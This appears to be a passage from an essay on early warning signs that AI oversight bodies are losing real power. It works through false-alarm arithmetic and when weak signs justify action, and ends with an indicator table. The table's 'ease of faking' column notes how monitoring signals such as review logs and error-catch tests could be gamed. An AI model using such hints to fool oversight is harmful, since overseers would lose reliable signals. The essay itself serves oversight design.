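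Statistical models lack some of these human habits. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced a system that sorts governments into four types, from liberal democracy down to closed autocracy, and estimates the risk that a country will drop at least one type within two years. According to V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, the system averages three machine-learning models that use more than 400 variables on 169 countries. Such drops are rare, with a chance of about 4 percent.

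In tests on the years 2010 to 2019, when a country that later moved down was paired with one that didn't, the system gave the first a higher risk about 85 percent of the time. This figure doesn't show how many alarms were right, and V-Dem reports no hit rate at a fixed alarm level. The closest measure is a score of 0.45, which is roughly the share of alarms that proved right, averaged over different alarm levels. Guessing would score 0.04. The system is therefore far better than chance, but by this average more than half of its alarms would be false.

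### The arithmetic of false alarms

False alarms are common even with good signs because most bodies are not about to fail. Suppose that 10 of 100 oversight bodies become hollow in a year. A sign appears in 80 percent of these and in 20 percent of the rest. It will correctly flag eight bodies and wrongly flag 18, so only eight of 26 alarms, or 31 percent, are right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = *b* × *h* ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

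Here *b* is the share of bodies that become hollow, *h* is the share of those that the sign catches, and *f* is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The absence of the sign is more informative, because only two of the 74 bodies without it (about 3 percent) become hollow.

A second sign of the same quality can help in two ways, depending on whether the observer waits for both signs or reacts to either one. The figures below assume the signs are independent, meaning that within each group of bodies, the appearance of one does not make the other more likely.

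| Alarm rule | Hollow bodies caught, of 10 | Healthy bodies flagged, of 90 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 8 | 18 | 31 percent |
| Both signs | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64 percent |
| Either sign | 9.6 | 32.4 | 23 percent |

Waiting for both signs doubles the share of correct alarms but misses more than a third of the bodies that become hollow. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that 10 percent of bodies become hollow in a year. If 2 percent did, an alarm based on one sign would be correct 8 percent of the time, and an alarm based on both would be correct 25 percent of the time. If 30 percent did, the figures would be 63 and 87 percent.

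In practice, signs are seldom independent, because one event often produces several of them. A new government may replace the head of a testing centre, pause its reports while it reviews policy, and move it to another department, all without wanting to weaken it. A budget freeze can cause departures, vacancies and late reports. Signs can also share a source. If one unnamed official tells a newspaper about both a new reporting line and an order to stop publishing, both claims depend on that official being right. Several of the signs at CAISSI appeared within months of one another in 2026, so counting each as separate evidence would exaggerate the case.

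Suppose the second sign also flags 60 percent of the healthy bodies that the first wrongly flags, instead of 20 percent, and 90 percent of the hollow bodies that the first catches. Both signs then flag 7.2 hollow bodies and 10.8 healthy ones. When both flag a body, they are right 40 percent of the time, only a little better than the 31 percent for one sign. An observer therefore gains most from pairing signs that have different innocent explanations and different sources. For example, a drop in the errors that an auditor's test catches is unlikely to have the same harmless cause as a new rule for appointing board members.

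Watching more signs creates more chances for a false alarm. If 12 independent signs each wrongly flagged 20 percent of healthy oversight bodies, a healthy body would have a 93 percent chance of showing at least one. The observer should decide in advance how many signs, and which combinations, will count as an alarm.

Comparable agencies can provide a rough false-alarm rate. If all 27 institutes and centres of the US National Institutes of Health had kept their independence, the 16 vacancies among them would mean a false-alarm rate of 59 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, only 13 percent of bodies with a vacancy would be hollow.

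### When to act on a weak sign

Whether a 31 percent chance justifies action depends on the action's downsides. Somer and McCoy (2026) describe in *Alarm or Caution?* how opponents of a government often disagree about how to respond to such risks. Some call for drastic measures at once, some want more evidence, and others see the danger but prefer ordinary politics because the public isn't yet convinced.

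Waiting to act can allow damage that is hard to reverse. In 2010 the Turkish government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most were popular reforms, but a few made it possible to pack the courts. Some democrats voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", and it passed. Somer and McCoy count 25 countries whose democracies have eroded since 1990. Only four regained their earlier level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. They were writing days before Orbán's defeat in Hungary.

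Drastic action can also backfire when the alarm is justified. Venezuela's opposition was right about the danger Hugo Chávez posed, but its response made that danger worse. It tried to remove him through a coup and a general strike, and its boycott of the 2005 legislative elections helped his party gain complete control of the legislature.

The more harm a response would do if nothing is wrong, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. If responding to a real problem saves *L*, and responding to a false alarm does harm *C*, action is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). Suppose that stopping a testing centre from becoming hollow is worth 20 units. If asking a healthy centre for its records does one unit of harm, a legislator should ask when the chance of a problem is above about 5 percent. Publicly accusing a healthy centre might do 20 units of harm,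 which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. One sign from the earlier example would justify the request but not the accusation, and two independent signs would justify both.

A correct alarm can look false later if people responded to it and fixed the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, reportedly regained its early access to American models within weeks of losing it. Someone who later checked only whether the institute had become hollow would count the interruption as a false alarm, although the access might not have returned without public attention to the loss. A fair record should include what people did after each alarm, and separate the signs that faded by themselves from those that someone corrected.

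### Twelve indicators for AI oversight

The table below applies these ideas to AI. Each lead time is the expected gap between a sign and the loss of actual power, inferred from how the sign works and from a few dated cases. There is no AI record yet to test these estimates against, and the signs' false-alarm rates are also unknown.

Changes in who controls an oversight body should come earliest, because new members or managers need time to change its decisions, but these changes also have many innocent explanations. Changes in what overseers can see or publish should leave less time, since a body that lacks information is already losing some of its power. A fall in the number of decisions that overseers change is closer to direct evidence of hollow oversight, but by then there may be little time to prevent it. Rule changes are hard to place in this order, since Anthropic loosened one rule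 eight days before it first applied and dropped another well before it could have forced a pause.

| Indicator | Data source | Measurable now? | Expected lead time (inference) | Main innocent explanation | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in who appoints, instructs or removes overseers | Laws, charters and delegation orders | Partly, since informal changes may leave no public document | 1 to 3 years | Ordinary reorganisation | Hard on paper, easy if control is informal |
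| Early departure of the head, or a long vacancy | Official announcements and archived staff pages | Yes | 6 to 24 months | Change of government or a better job elsewhere | Hard for dates, easy for reasons |
| Fall in money and staff per model tested | Budgets, staff lists and records of tests | Partly, since lists of tests are incomplete | 6 to 24 months | Better testing tools | Moderate, by testing fewer models |
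| Growing gap in how often drafters adopt comparable requests from companies and others | Comment forms and successive drafts | Partly, since forms omit the commenter's employer | 6 to 24 months | One side writes better proposals | Moderate, by settling the wording before the first draft |
| Loosening of a rule that could delay a model | Archived versions of safety policies | Yes, where companies publish them | Days to 2 years | The old rule was badly written | Hard if outsiders keep the old versions |
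| More days between a model's first internal use and outside access | Company logs and evaluators' reports | Partly, since companies seldom publish the first date | 3 to 12 months | A minor update needs less testing | Moderate, by giving early but shallow access |
| More refused requests for access, or more withheld conclusions | Evaluators' reports | Partly, where contracts allow disclosure | 3 to 12 months | Security or trade secrets | Moderate, if evaluators learn not to ask |
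| Fall in the share of completed tests published, by developer | A register of completed tests | No, because outsiders can count only what appears | 3 to 12 months | Details could help attackers | Moderate, by publishing harmless results |
| Fewer minutes of human review per item, read with the backlog | Review logs | Only inside companies | 3 to 12 months | Tools point reviewers to the risky parts | Easy, by leaving pages open |
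| Fall in the share of inserted errors caught | Tests by an independent auditor | Only inside companies that run such tests | 0 to 12 months | The errors became harder | Moderate, by choosing easier errors |
| Fewer objections that change what a company builds, releases or delays | Dated records of decisions | Only inside companies | 0 to 6 months | Staff propose safer plans | Moderate, by recording trivial changes |
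| Fewer enforcement actions per serious incident, by company | Regulators' records and independent lists of incidents | Partly, since many incidents stay secret | Little or none | The regulator has too few staff | Moderate, by bringing trivial cases |
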